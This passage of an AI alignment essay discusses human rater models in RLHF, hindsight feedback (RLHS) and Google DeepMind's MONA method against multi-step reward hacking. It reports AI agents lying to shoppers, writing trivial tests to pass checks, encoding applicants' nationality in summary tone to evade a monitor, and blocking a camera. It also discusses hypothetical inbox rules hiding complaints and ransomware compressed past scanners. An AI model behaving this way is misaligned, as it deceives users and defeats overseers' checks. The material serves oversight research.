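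Habits may contain forecasts in a similar way. A chess player who dislikes moving the king's pawns early may not be predicting anything about the current game, but probably learned this dislike from games that went badly. Someone who rates moves by this habit passes on a prediction based on past games, which is reliable only while new games resemble the old ones. Shah's examples therefore show that people can rate without forecasting at that moment, but their ratings may still depend on their beliefs about what leads to what.

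A moral rule may depend less on beliefs about outcomes. Someone can reject killing a person for their organs regardless of what they expect to result. But they still have to recognise that a proposed action is a killing, which requires the concept of killing and some idea of what the action does. A killing is easy to recognise when it is done with a scalpel, and harder when it is a change to a hospital's scheduling software that will leave one patient without treatment. If an overseer rates actions by rules, the AI may therefore inherit fewer of the overseer's predictions, but it still inherits the concepts used to state the rules.

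### What people's preferences reflect

Experiments can show how far people look ahead in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers often show a person two short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and train a system on the answers. They usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards received during the clip. Someone who judged this way would ignore what might happen after the clip ended.

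Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret instead. If $v_*(s)$ is the value of acting as well as possible from state $s$, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[v_*(s_t) - q_*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Each term measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. In the email example, proposing a time at once has a regret of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

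One illustration compares two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, so the first clip has the higher partial return. The escape has lower regret, however, because regret takes account of the crash that is about to happen in the first clip.

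To compare the models, Knox and colleagues had each person judge 40 to 50 pairs of clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. They first let people drive the van and taught them what each event was worth as a sum of money. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

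Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. Its average cross-entropy loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means regret typically gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. In two large groups of pairs where the difference in partial return was constant, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. Both results suggest that people considered what could happen after the clip ended, although much about their choices remained unexplained.

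The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in tasks they know little about. In their driving task, the researchers deliberately made bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to find. Regret still did better, even though this made its assumption partly false.

The wording of the question can change how far ahead people look. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery task again and asked groups of nine people different questions. The neutral question was which path they preferred. When the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", the answers moved towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. When they asked which path reflected "better decision-making", the answers moved towards regret,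 but by too little to rule out chance.

That may be because people were already close to regret. In another experiment, the researchers trained ten people to judge by partial return, then gave them a new task with a spaceship. Those people followed partial return less closely than untrained people followed regret. Training people to calculate regret had no clear effect on how they judged the new task, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training tired them out. So people seem to follow regret naturally but find it laborious to calculate. This fits Shah's description of people judging by habit, but it also supports Ngo, because their habitual judgments include a forecast.

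*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly claims that people judge an unfinished piece of behaviour by imagining how it is likely to turn out, and that they have preferences even when the immediate rewards are equal.

If raters judge actions by where they expect them to lead, a mistaken view of how the world works will affect their ratings. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to reach treasure on a grid as quickly as possible. The rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, and so prefers a clip in which it heads for the left edge. An agent that learns from regret-based ratings can have an accurate model of the grid, including the wall at that edge, and still push against the wall, because that would be the best action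 if the rater were right. The agent is then acting on the rater's false prediction, which the rater could correct by watching the robot hit the wall once.

### Guessing what the agent will do next

Regret assumes that after the clip ends, the agent will act as well as possible. A rater who thinks the agent is clumsy has no reason to assume this. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, therefore propose that people rate actions by how they expect the agent to behave afterwards. If $\pi_b$ is the policy the rater believes the agent will follow, the score of a clip is

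$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big[q_{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t) - v_{\pi_b}(s_t)\big]$$

and the higher the score, the more likely the rater is to prefer the clip. Here $v_{\pi_b}(s)$ is the value of following the believed policy from state $s$. If the rater believes that the agent will behave perfectly, this is the regret model again.

The main example is a car that can take either a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one far from it. The clip of the cliff road shows the car arriving sooner, with no accident. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer that clip. But if the car can't reproduce the drive exactly, or drives less well afterwards, it may go over the edge.

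Suppose, using invented numbers, that arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the long road is worth 7, and going over the cliff is worth −100. A rater who thinks the car has a 1% chance of going over values the cliff road at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and so prefers it. If the true chance is 5%, the cliff road is worth only 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and a car that follows the rater's preference does 2.5 worse on average than it would on the long road. The two roads are equally good when the chance is about 2.7%, so a rater who is wrong by a few percentage points can teach the car to take the worse road.

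Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that such a mistake can do. They compare the rater's belief with an ideal belief, which is one that leads to the best policy the training could produce. If the rater's value for one action in one state differs from the ideal by $\delta$, then

$$J_{\text{rater}} \ge J_{\text{ideal}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J$ is the total reward that the trained agent can expect. The mistake matters only if it makes the wrong action look best. This can happen only if the action's true value is within $\delta$ of the best action's, so taking it costs at most $\delta$ each time. In the worst case the agent is in that state at every step, and the discounted steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

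In the cliff example, the rater overvalues the cliff road by 8.9 − 4.5 = 4.4, and the resulting loss is 2.5 because the car makes the choice only once. If an agent faced the same choice repeatedly with $\gamma = 0.9$, a mistake of 0.5 could cause a loss of up to 5, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, up to 50. A mistake about a state the agent seldom visits causes a proportionally smaller loss.

The theorem assumes that raters compare single steps and never choose at random, and that the agent learns a separate action for every state and obeys all the preferences. Modern neural networks don't learn each state separately, so a mistaken rating in one state can change what they do in others, an effect the limit doesn't cover.

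The researchers tested a less ideal case by simulating an agent on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent sometimes acted at random, and simulated raters assumed a level of randomness that could be right or wrong. The table gives the average reward after training.

| Randomness the rater assumed | Actual 0 | Actual 0.1 | Actual 0.3 | Actual 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
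| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was an agent with randomness of 0.1, which did better when the rater assumed perfect behaviour. Raters who assumed perfect behaviour taught the more erratic agents to walk close to the cliffs, and these agents often fell off.

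These raters were programs designed to follow the belief-based model. To find out whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their preferences, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people for a study with a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove the same route for the same length of time, once quickly and once more cautiously. For example, it might overtake a slow car in one clip and stay behind it in the other. All the driving was legal, and no clip showed an accident.

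The researchers removed people who failed attention checks and equalized the groups at 46 people each. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extreme confidence. The groups differed (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the pair than the less cautious. Neither of these two groups differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

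The clips were the same for everyone, so the difference can't have come from what the car did in them. The natural explanation is that people were also judging what the car might do next, but the crash video could also have made them warier of fast driving in any car. The researchers asked people which skills the car needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate how safe each answer made the car sound. The ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crash. This suggests the video changed people's opinion of this particular car, although it doesn't rule out a general increase in caution.

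A belief about how well a car drives is a prediction, and raters can improve it by watching the car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of the agent's current behaviour during training. They warn that a developer could also use this method to manipulate the ratings by hiding the agent's failures.

### Raters who already share the concepts

In all these experiments, the raters understood what they were rating. Knox and colleagues taught people what a sheep and a roadblock were worth, removed anyone who preferred hitting the sheep to avoiding it, and discarded every answer of "can't tell". These exclusions make sense in a study of how people weigh rewards, but they leave out raters who don't understand what they are looking at. Dandekar and colleagues chose driving because most people already have strong intuitions about it.

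The quantity $\delta$ depends on a similar assumption. It compares two values for the same action in the same state, so the rater and the ideal have to divide the world into the same states and actions. Marklund and Van Roy assume that the person's reward depends on an observable state, and they call this a strong assumption. A person who cares whether a passenger is frightened has to infer the fear, and may disagree with an AI about what counts as fear even after both have seen the whole journey.

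The experiments are therefore good evidence that approval carries over the overseer's predictions, including predictions about the AI itself, but almost no evidence about whether it carries over the overseer's concepts. To test that, researchers would have to put raters in the position of Wentworth's premodern thinker faced with genetic engineering.

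## Rating before or after the consequences are seen

Foresight approval is a rating based on what the rater expects an action to do. In hindsight feedback, the rater sees the action's real or simulated consequences before rating it. Seeing the consequences first should correct many of an overseer's false predictions. For example, a rater who wrongly believes that a robot can leave a grid on the left and reappear on the right can correct that belief by watching the robot hit the wall once.

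Rating an action after seeing its consequences can reward an AI for hiding the bad ones. For example, the email assistant's owner might approve a courteous draft without knowing that the colleague reads courtesy as sarcasm. If the owner waits for the angry reply before rating the draft, the assistant learns to write differently. But it could also get good ratings by hiding angry replies from its owner.

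### What hindsight corrects

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps to rate advice after seeing its consequences. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers in an online marketplace, recommend restaurants and help students choose courses. In the marketplace, a customer might need a television with a very sharp 8K picture. Three sets are on offer, and only the chatbot can see their full specifications. The customer asks it questions, then buys one set or none.

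The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a set that lacks the required feature. For a suitable set, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the customer pays $1,500 when the cheapest suitable set costs $1,000, the utility is 0.67.

A larger language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations. In one version of the training, it judged the service right after the customer's decision, as in ordinary RLHF. In the other, which Liang and colleagues call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it simulated what happened next, such as the customer finding out whether the new television had 8K, before judging the service.

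One marketplace chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average true utility was −0.71. In one example, a chatbot trained this way said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With training on simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern.

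The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two marketplace chatbots. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
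| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots before they learned the outcome, so their immediate ratings gave almost no sign of which one served them better.

Liang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing two quantities:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_H(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[EU(s,z)]$$

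Here $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and $s$ is the state of the world, including which televisions have 8K. $EU(s,z)$ is the expected utility when a customer in state of mind $z$ acts in world $s$. The foresight value averages $EU(s,z)$ over the customer's beliefs about the world, $b_H$, which the chatbot can change by what it says. The hindsight value averages it over a simulator's beliefs, $P_W$, which stay the same if the simulator hasn't read the conversation.

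Suppose, with invented numbers, that a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot falsely says that a set has 8K. The customer, now 95% sure that it does, buys it and expects a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so an immediate rating rewards the lie. A simulator given only the fact that 30% of such sets have 8K would value the purchase at 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than buying nothing. The simulator can discourage the lie without being accurate, but an estimate above 50% would encourage it. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own, smaller model as the simulator, true utility was still 0.12.

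The rater also has to see enough of the consequences. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, the rater's estimate of the difference between two policies can be wrong by up to $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is about 3.1 after ten steps and less than 0.05 after fifty.

The customers' mistakes are all prediction errors. They know what 8K resolution is and are wrong only about which sets have it. The mathematical analysis likewise assumes that the human and the AI share a world model and differ only in their beliefs about the world's current state. Someone who lacked the relevant concept could watch every consequence and still not know how to rate it.

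### Hacks that take several steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, make the case against rating by outcomes in *MONA* (2025). They were trying to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through behaviour its designer would reject if they understood it.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two forms of reward hacking. In the single-step form, one undesired action gets a high reward, as when a chatbot tells a customer what the customer wants to hear. In the multi-step form, an undesired strategy needs at least two steps together to get a high total reward. They expect this form to be much harder to detect. A longer sequence gives the agent more options, and its early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations no human has seen before.

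Hiding the replies is a multi-step hack, and training can produce it, as in this example with invented numbers. The assistant first decides whether to add an inbox rule that files angry messages out of sight. The owner finds the rule pointless and rates it 0.4, versus 0.5 for leaving the inbox alone. The assistant then sends the email and gets a score that depends on the replies the owner sees. This score averages 0.6 without the rule and 1 with it.

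An agent trained to maximise the total gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 by adding the rule and 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 by leaving the inbox alone, so it adds the rule. An agent trained on each step separately compares 0.4 with 0.5 and leaves the inbox alone. The owner only had to rate the rule slightly below doing nothing, without needing to discover what it was for.

### Short-sighted training and far-sighted ratings

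MONA turns this comparison into a training method. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose the action with the highest action value, which counts later rewards as well as the immediate one. MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds a rating from the overseer, so the agent's choice in state $s_i$ becomes:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \big)$$

The instant reward $r^I$ is the reward the task gives at that step. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. When training neural networks, the researchers split each recorded run into one-step episodes and trained on these as usual.

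The agent can still carry out long plans. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain in a blog post, also called *MONA*, that training gives the agent foresight only through the overseer's ratings, so it learns long-term plans whose steps made sense to the overseer in advance.

This works only if approval does not depend on observing what the agent's action leads to. The overseer may put a lot of effort into forecasting, for example by hiring a research team or hearing the agent explain its reasons, but must not carry out the action and rate the result. This condition also rules out several popular methods that automatically rate each step by working backwards from whether the final answer was right.

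Commenting on the blog post, Shah said he would probably relax the ban slightly by letting the overseer of an agent that uses a computer see the immediate result of each action. An overseer who absent-mindedly approved a click on the wrong link would then notice the mistake. Shah thought this seemed safe and would help avoid many such errors.

### What the theorem covers

The main theorem uses a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each quantity to the ones it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it could do better by setting that quantity directly. In a diagram with one decision, it has this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the quantity, to part of the agent's score.

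For an ordinary agent choosing action $a_i$, the diagram contains the chain

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

for every later step $j$, where $s_i$ is the state the action affects first. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. For a MONA agent, only two chains reach the score. Both pass from the action through $s_i$, and they end at the instant reward and the approval for the current step. The theorem concludes that the agent has an incentive to control $s_i$ and its two current rewards, but none of the later states $s_{i+1}, \dots, s_T$ or rewards $r_{i+1}, \dots, r_T$.

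The proof requires the overseer to rate the action before seeing $s_{i+1}$. If the overseer waited, there would be a new chain, $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to r^A_i$, and the agent would again have an incentive to control $s_{i+1}$.

Because the current approval stays on the list, the agent also has a reason to manipulate the overseer, for instance by making a bad action look promising. The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so a model could still acquire goals in some other way and pursue them over many steps. A multi-step hack could also happen to look best to the overseer at every stage.

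Nothing in the proof requires the overseer's forecasts to be accurate. Accuracy matters for how well the agent performs, which two further results address. If approval equals the value of acting as well as possible from the next state on, MONA finds the best policy for the task. If it equals the value of an expert continuing with policy $\pi$, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state:

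$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_\pi(s)$$

An agent that only imitated the expert could at best match them. An agent can improve on the expert by comparing how well the expert would do after each available action and taking the best one. But this assumes the expert knows how well they would do, and the guarantee doesn't cover the overseer's prediction errors.

### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which ordinary training was likely to produce a multi-step hack, and compared it with MONA in each. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same ratings and differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.

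In test-driven development, a version of Google's Gemini model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes a program to pass them. Another language model rates the tests for validity and correctness but isn't told to check whether they cover the whole problem. The program's reward is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, with a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to be a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it.

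After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make its tests trivial. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on tests that neither agent had written.

It isn't obvious why the MONA agent wrote varied tests, since ten copies of a correct test are also correct. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, said that the rating model probably gave higher ratings to more comprehensive tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a rater that judged only correctness. If Lindner is right, MONA succeeded here partly because the rater's scores already reflected some idea of what good tests look like.

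MONA doesn't stop the agent from cheating within the second step. The agent could write a program that recognised each test input and printed the expected answer. Some agents did this, but such programs are long, so the length penalty outweighed the benefit.

To build the loan environment, the researchers generated applications and marked each for acceptance if income exceeded expenses and for rejection otherwise, then reversed 30% of the marks at random. They then made every applicant marked for acceptance Welsh and every other applicant English. Cash flow therefore predicts the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality always predicts it. The agent first summarises an application, while a monitor penalises any reference to nationality. The agent then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the summary.

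A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, which should have been impossible without using nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

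The ordinary agent had hidden applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the agent described her debts as very low compared with her income. When she was English, it warned that she had very little money left over. Someone who saw only one of these summaries would find it reasonable.

Camera Dropbox is a small grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, so it can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in.

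Here the researchers varied how far ahead the agent planned, from one step (MONA) to fifty (ordinary training). They calculated the approval from a policy that did the task as intended, and added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. With perfect approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. But even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without any hacking at some planning horizons.

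Agents hacked more with very noisy approval than with no approval at all, although agents without approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task. In another test, an agent that always blocked the camera at the start stopped doing so after training with MONA. This suggests that MONA changes what the agent gains from hacking, as well as making it less likely to discover the hack.

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already had the right answer. The results show how an agent behaves when given good or slightly faulty foresight, but they don't show that a person could supply foresight of that quality for a harder task.

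### When outcomes leak back in

There are many ways to obtain approval, and some depend on outcomes more than others. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose point the overseer can't see |
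| The overseer relies on a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score that comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer copies its rewards | The same as ordinary training |

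The main experiments with language models used the second method. To test something like the fourth, the researchers returned to the loan applications. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which they did not train any further, and used the score of its decision as approval for the summary. The agent learned to write gloomier summaries for English applicants, which led the frozen copy to reject more of them. This happened even though the agent could no longer coordinate with its later self. Short-sighted training did not prevent the hack, because the outcome was now part of the rating.

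This raised a doubt about the original loan result, because if a summary's tone alone could sway an untrained decision-maker, the ordinary agent might never have needed two coordinated steps. The researchers checked by giving a frozen model the ordinary agent's summaries from different stages of the agent's training. Early on, the frozen model did nearly as well with them as the agent did. Later the agent did much better, so it had learned to read signals in its own summaries that the frozen model missed.

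The outcomes an overseer expects can also affect the rating. Filan described an overseer who can foresee that a plan will get a good result but not how. For example, the overseer might correctly expect that a company set up by the AI will show a profit in its accounts, without realising that the profit will come from fraud. The danger comes from this partial foresight, since an overseer who foresaw nothing would see no reason to approve the plan, and one who foresaw everything would object.

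In the email example, suppose the owner realises that the inbox rule will reduce visible complaints but doesn't ask why, and rates it 0.7 instead of 0.4. A MONA agent would then add the rule. Lindner agreed that such cases would defeat the method, but he thought they would be rare when a person imagines the consequences. He found it hard to think of stories in which someone predicts the future very well and still misses what is wrong with the path to it. He accepted one exception, a prediction market, because some traders might see that a plan would score well and have no reason to say how.

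His intuition seems reasonable for plans that a person could describe in full. It is less convincing for a company or a computer program that will pursue a target by means nobody has worked out yet. Filan suggested a rule against approving such optimisers, but pointed out that they are hard to recognise, since even asking a friend for help resembles setting one up.

### Approval from a learned model

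No person can rate every step of a long training run, so in practice a model has to learn to predict the ratings. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this with the published code. In the released data from the original neural-network runs, ordinary training ended with the agent hacking 91.5% of the time and behaving as intended 7.7% of the time. Under MONA with perfect approval, it hacked 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

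Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers. One learned to predict whether an action would be part of an intended run, and the other whether it would be part of a hack. The difference between the two predictions served as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time.

An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat at it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back.

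The classifiers also depended on being able to tell a hack from legitimate behavior. That is easy in a grid where blocking a camera is the only hack. With the loan summaries, someone would first have to suspect that a summary's tone could convey the applicant's nationality.

### Which rating to use

MONA and RLHS deal with different failures, though their advice seems opposite. Farquhar and colleagues reply that Liang and colleagues used hindsight against a single-step hack, in which the AI tells people what they like to hear. For very capable systems, Farquhar and colleagues think it would be safer to keep foresight approval and fix single-step hacks with scalable oversight, meaning methods such as debate that help people judge an AI's work.

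The reply is fair, but the shopping results show how much those other methods have to handle. Lindner told Filan that RLHF as developers usually practise it is already a kind of MONA, because it trains a model on ratings of single responses. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings is therefore close to a MONA agent with the customer as its overseer, and it left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. MONA's theorem is consistent with this, since the agent has an incentive to control the current approval.

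The shopping tasks gave Liang and colleagues little chance to find the failure that worries Farquhar and colleagues, because the chatbot couldn't change facts such as whether a television had 8K. If it could also edit the product descriptions that the simulator relied on, it could make the simulated outcome look good too, and ratings given in hindsight would reward it for doing so.

This suggests that hindsight is most useful when the agent can't affect the evidence about what happened, and foresight when it can. But the overseer has to rely on their own model of the world to judge whether the agent can affect that evidence.

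### Move 37

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, in 2016, looked like a blunder to top players, who later judged it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because it depended on foresight that human experts didn't have.

Filan thought the example was less damaging than it sounds. When Lee returned to the board and saw the move, he studied it carefully instead of dismissing it. Commentators found it unusual but soon began to see the point. Filan thought a top player of the time might have rated it highly, although an amateur would not have. Some openings that Go programs later discovered are harder cases, because a person may have to follow ten more moves before the first one makes sense.

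Lindner replied that a team of experts debating each move might be able to approve such play, since people can judge ideas they would never have had. He can often tell that a student's research proposal is excellent even when he couldn't have come up with it. He expects MONA agents to become significantly superhuman in this way, though perhaps not as strong as the best agents trained on outcomes. Filan proposed testing this by training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner was keen to see someone try it.

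In Go, giving up strategies that the overseer doesn't understand has little benefit, because the rules determine exactly who has won, however strange the winning moves were. The same is true of formal mathematics, where a program can check a finished proof however odd its construction is. Farquhar and colleagues were concerned with tasks where the score might be wrong and nobody can tell whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or exploits the error.

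Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to make money using a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. If a scanner catches the ransomware, an ordinary agent that trains against the scanner may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent has no reason to, because compressing the code doesn't look like progress to the overseer, even one who has never thought about evading scanners. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for systems whose hacks people could no longer detect. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

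Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight enlarges that area, while MONA removes the agent's incentive to leave it. The overseer's world model determines which strategies fall inside it. MONA relies on the agent inheriting that model, because the agent learns about the future beyond its current step only from what the overseer expects.

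If the overseer's forecasts are wrong, the agent's plans will be wrong in the same way. The overseer can improve those forecasts by studying how the agent's earlier actions turned out, as long as the results are genuine. If the agent had hidden the angry replies, the overseer would wrongly conclude that inbox rules make colleagues happier, and would start approving them in advance.

When the overseer lacks a concept, MONA depends on how the unfamiliar action looks to them. Lindner expects that the first steps of a hack will seem weird, and that an overseer who doesn't understand them will therefore rate them low. Ten copies of the same test do look weird. But the medieval farmer who mistook a change to the seed for ordinary breeding would not have found it weird. The farmer would have approved it, and MONA would have trained the AI to make the change.

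## Whether a shared list of actions needs shared concepts

The medieval farmer and the AI could both have pointed to the same seed and the same change to it, although the farmer thought the change was breeding. This suggests that people who disagree about what the world contains might still be able to share a list of things an AI could do, and rate or vote on each item without settling the disagreement. Such a list would be most useful to a group of overseers, but it has problems even when there is only one.

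### Approving a string of bits

Christiano's essay *Concrete approval-directed agents*, on Arbital, describes a design that programmers could start writing straight away. Its list of actions is about as neutral as possible, since every action is a string of 0s and 1s. One learning system, A, proposes a string, and 99% of the time the machine carries it out. The rest of the time, a second learning system, B, decides whether to challenge the proposal. The machine goes ahead unless B challenges it, in which case a human operator scores A on whether the proposal seems good and B on whether the challenge was appropriate, and A has to propose an action again.

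Two operators with nothing else in common could compare a proposal digit by digit and confirm that it was the same one, but that would not give either of them grounds to approve it. A string's effect depends on the machine that runs it and what that machine is connected to, so the same digits might open a valve in one building and dim the lights in another. In Christiano's summary of the design, the system therefore sends the operator a description of the action. He hopes that AI systems will be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them, and that operators will be able to use the explanations to tell correct actions from incorrect ones.

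### One event, many descriptions

One piece of behaviour can have several true descriptions. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagines a man moving his arm up and down on a pump handle. He is also pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people who live there. She points out that a person can know what they are doing under some descriptions and not under others.

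Donald Davidson gave a gentler example in a 1963 essay, quoted in the online discussion *Reading Group*. He flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. According to *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of university notes, he turned on the light intentionally because he wanted to, but he did not want to alert anyone. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father with a single blow.

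Approval similarly depends on how an action is described. Suppose an AI is pumping poisoned water into a house, which both replenishes the water supply and poisons the inhabitants. The householder would approve of replenishing the supply but not of poisoning the inhabitants. The AI might know both descriptions, but the householder's verdict depends on which they have heard.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an alternative view, that the consequences of a movement belong to further actions, which the movement generates. On that view, the man at the pump performs several actions rather than one, and whoever draws up the list has to decide which to include. The list then depends on that person's concepts even before anyone rates the actions.

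The descriptions also differ in how much they depend on later events. The man is "poisoning the inhabitants" only if somebody drinks the water, but he is "moving his arm" whatever happens next. Anscombe asks when exactly he does the poisoning. An overseer who rates the poisoning is rating an outcome, even though the words describe an action. An overseer who rates only the arm movement doesn't have to forecast anything, but has no reason to approve or refuse.

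### One command, two verdicts

Suppose the email assistant can also manage its owner's files, and it proposes a command that deletes any files in a shared folder that have gone unopened for two years. The owner approves if the assistant says the command will clear out unused files to make space, but refuses if it says the command will delete the only copy of the office lease. Both descriptions are true of exactly the same command.

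In Savage's decision theory, an act is a function that gives an outcome for each possible state of the world, so nobody can write down an act without first listing the states. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the disk will fill up this year and stop work, causing a loss of 4, unless somebody deletes some files. There is also a separate 20% chance that the landlord will dispute the terms of the lease, in which case an owner without a copy would lose 50.

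| State | Probability | Run the command | Leave the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk fills up, no dispute | 0.4 | 0 | −4 |
| Disk fills up, dispute | 0.1 | −50 | −4 |
| Disk has room, no dispute | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Disk has room, dispute | 0.1 | −50 | 0 |
| Expected value | | −10 | −2 |

An owner who has heard only about unused files considers two states, one in which the disk fills up and one in which it doesn't. Running the command is then worth 0 and leaving the files is worth −2. The command is at least as good as leaving the files in both states, so no further evidence about the disk could give the owner a reason to refuse. The owner needs a longer list of states, and one sentence about the lease can supply it because the owner knows what a lease is. If an action didn't fit the owner's model at all, there might be no sentence that could supply the missing states.

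The owner and the assistant therefore share a list of commands but not a list of acts. For a command $b$, the owner evaluates a function $f_b: S \to X$ from the owner's states to the owner's outcomes, while the assistant may evaluate a function with different states and outcomes.

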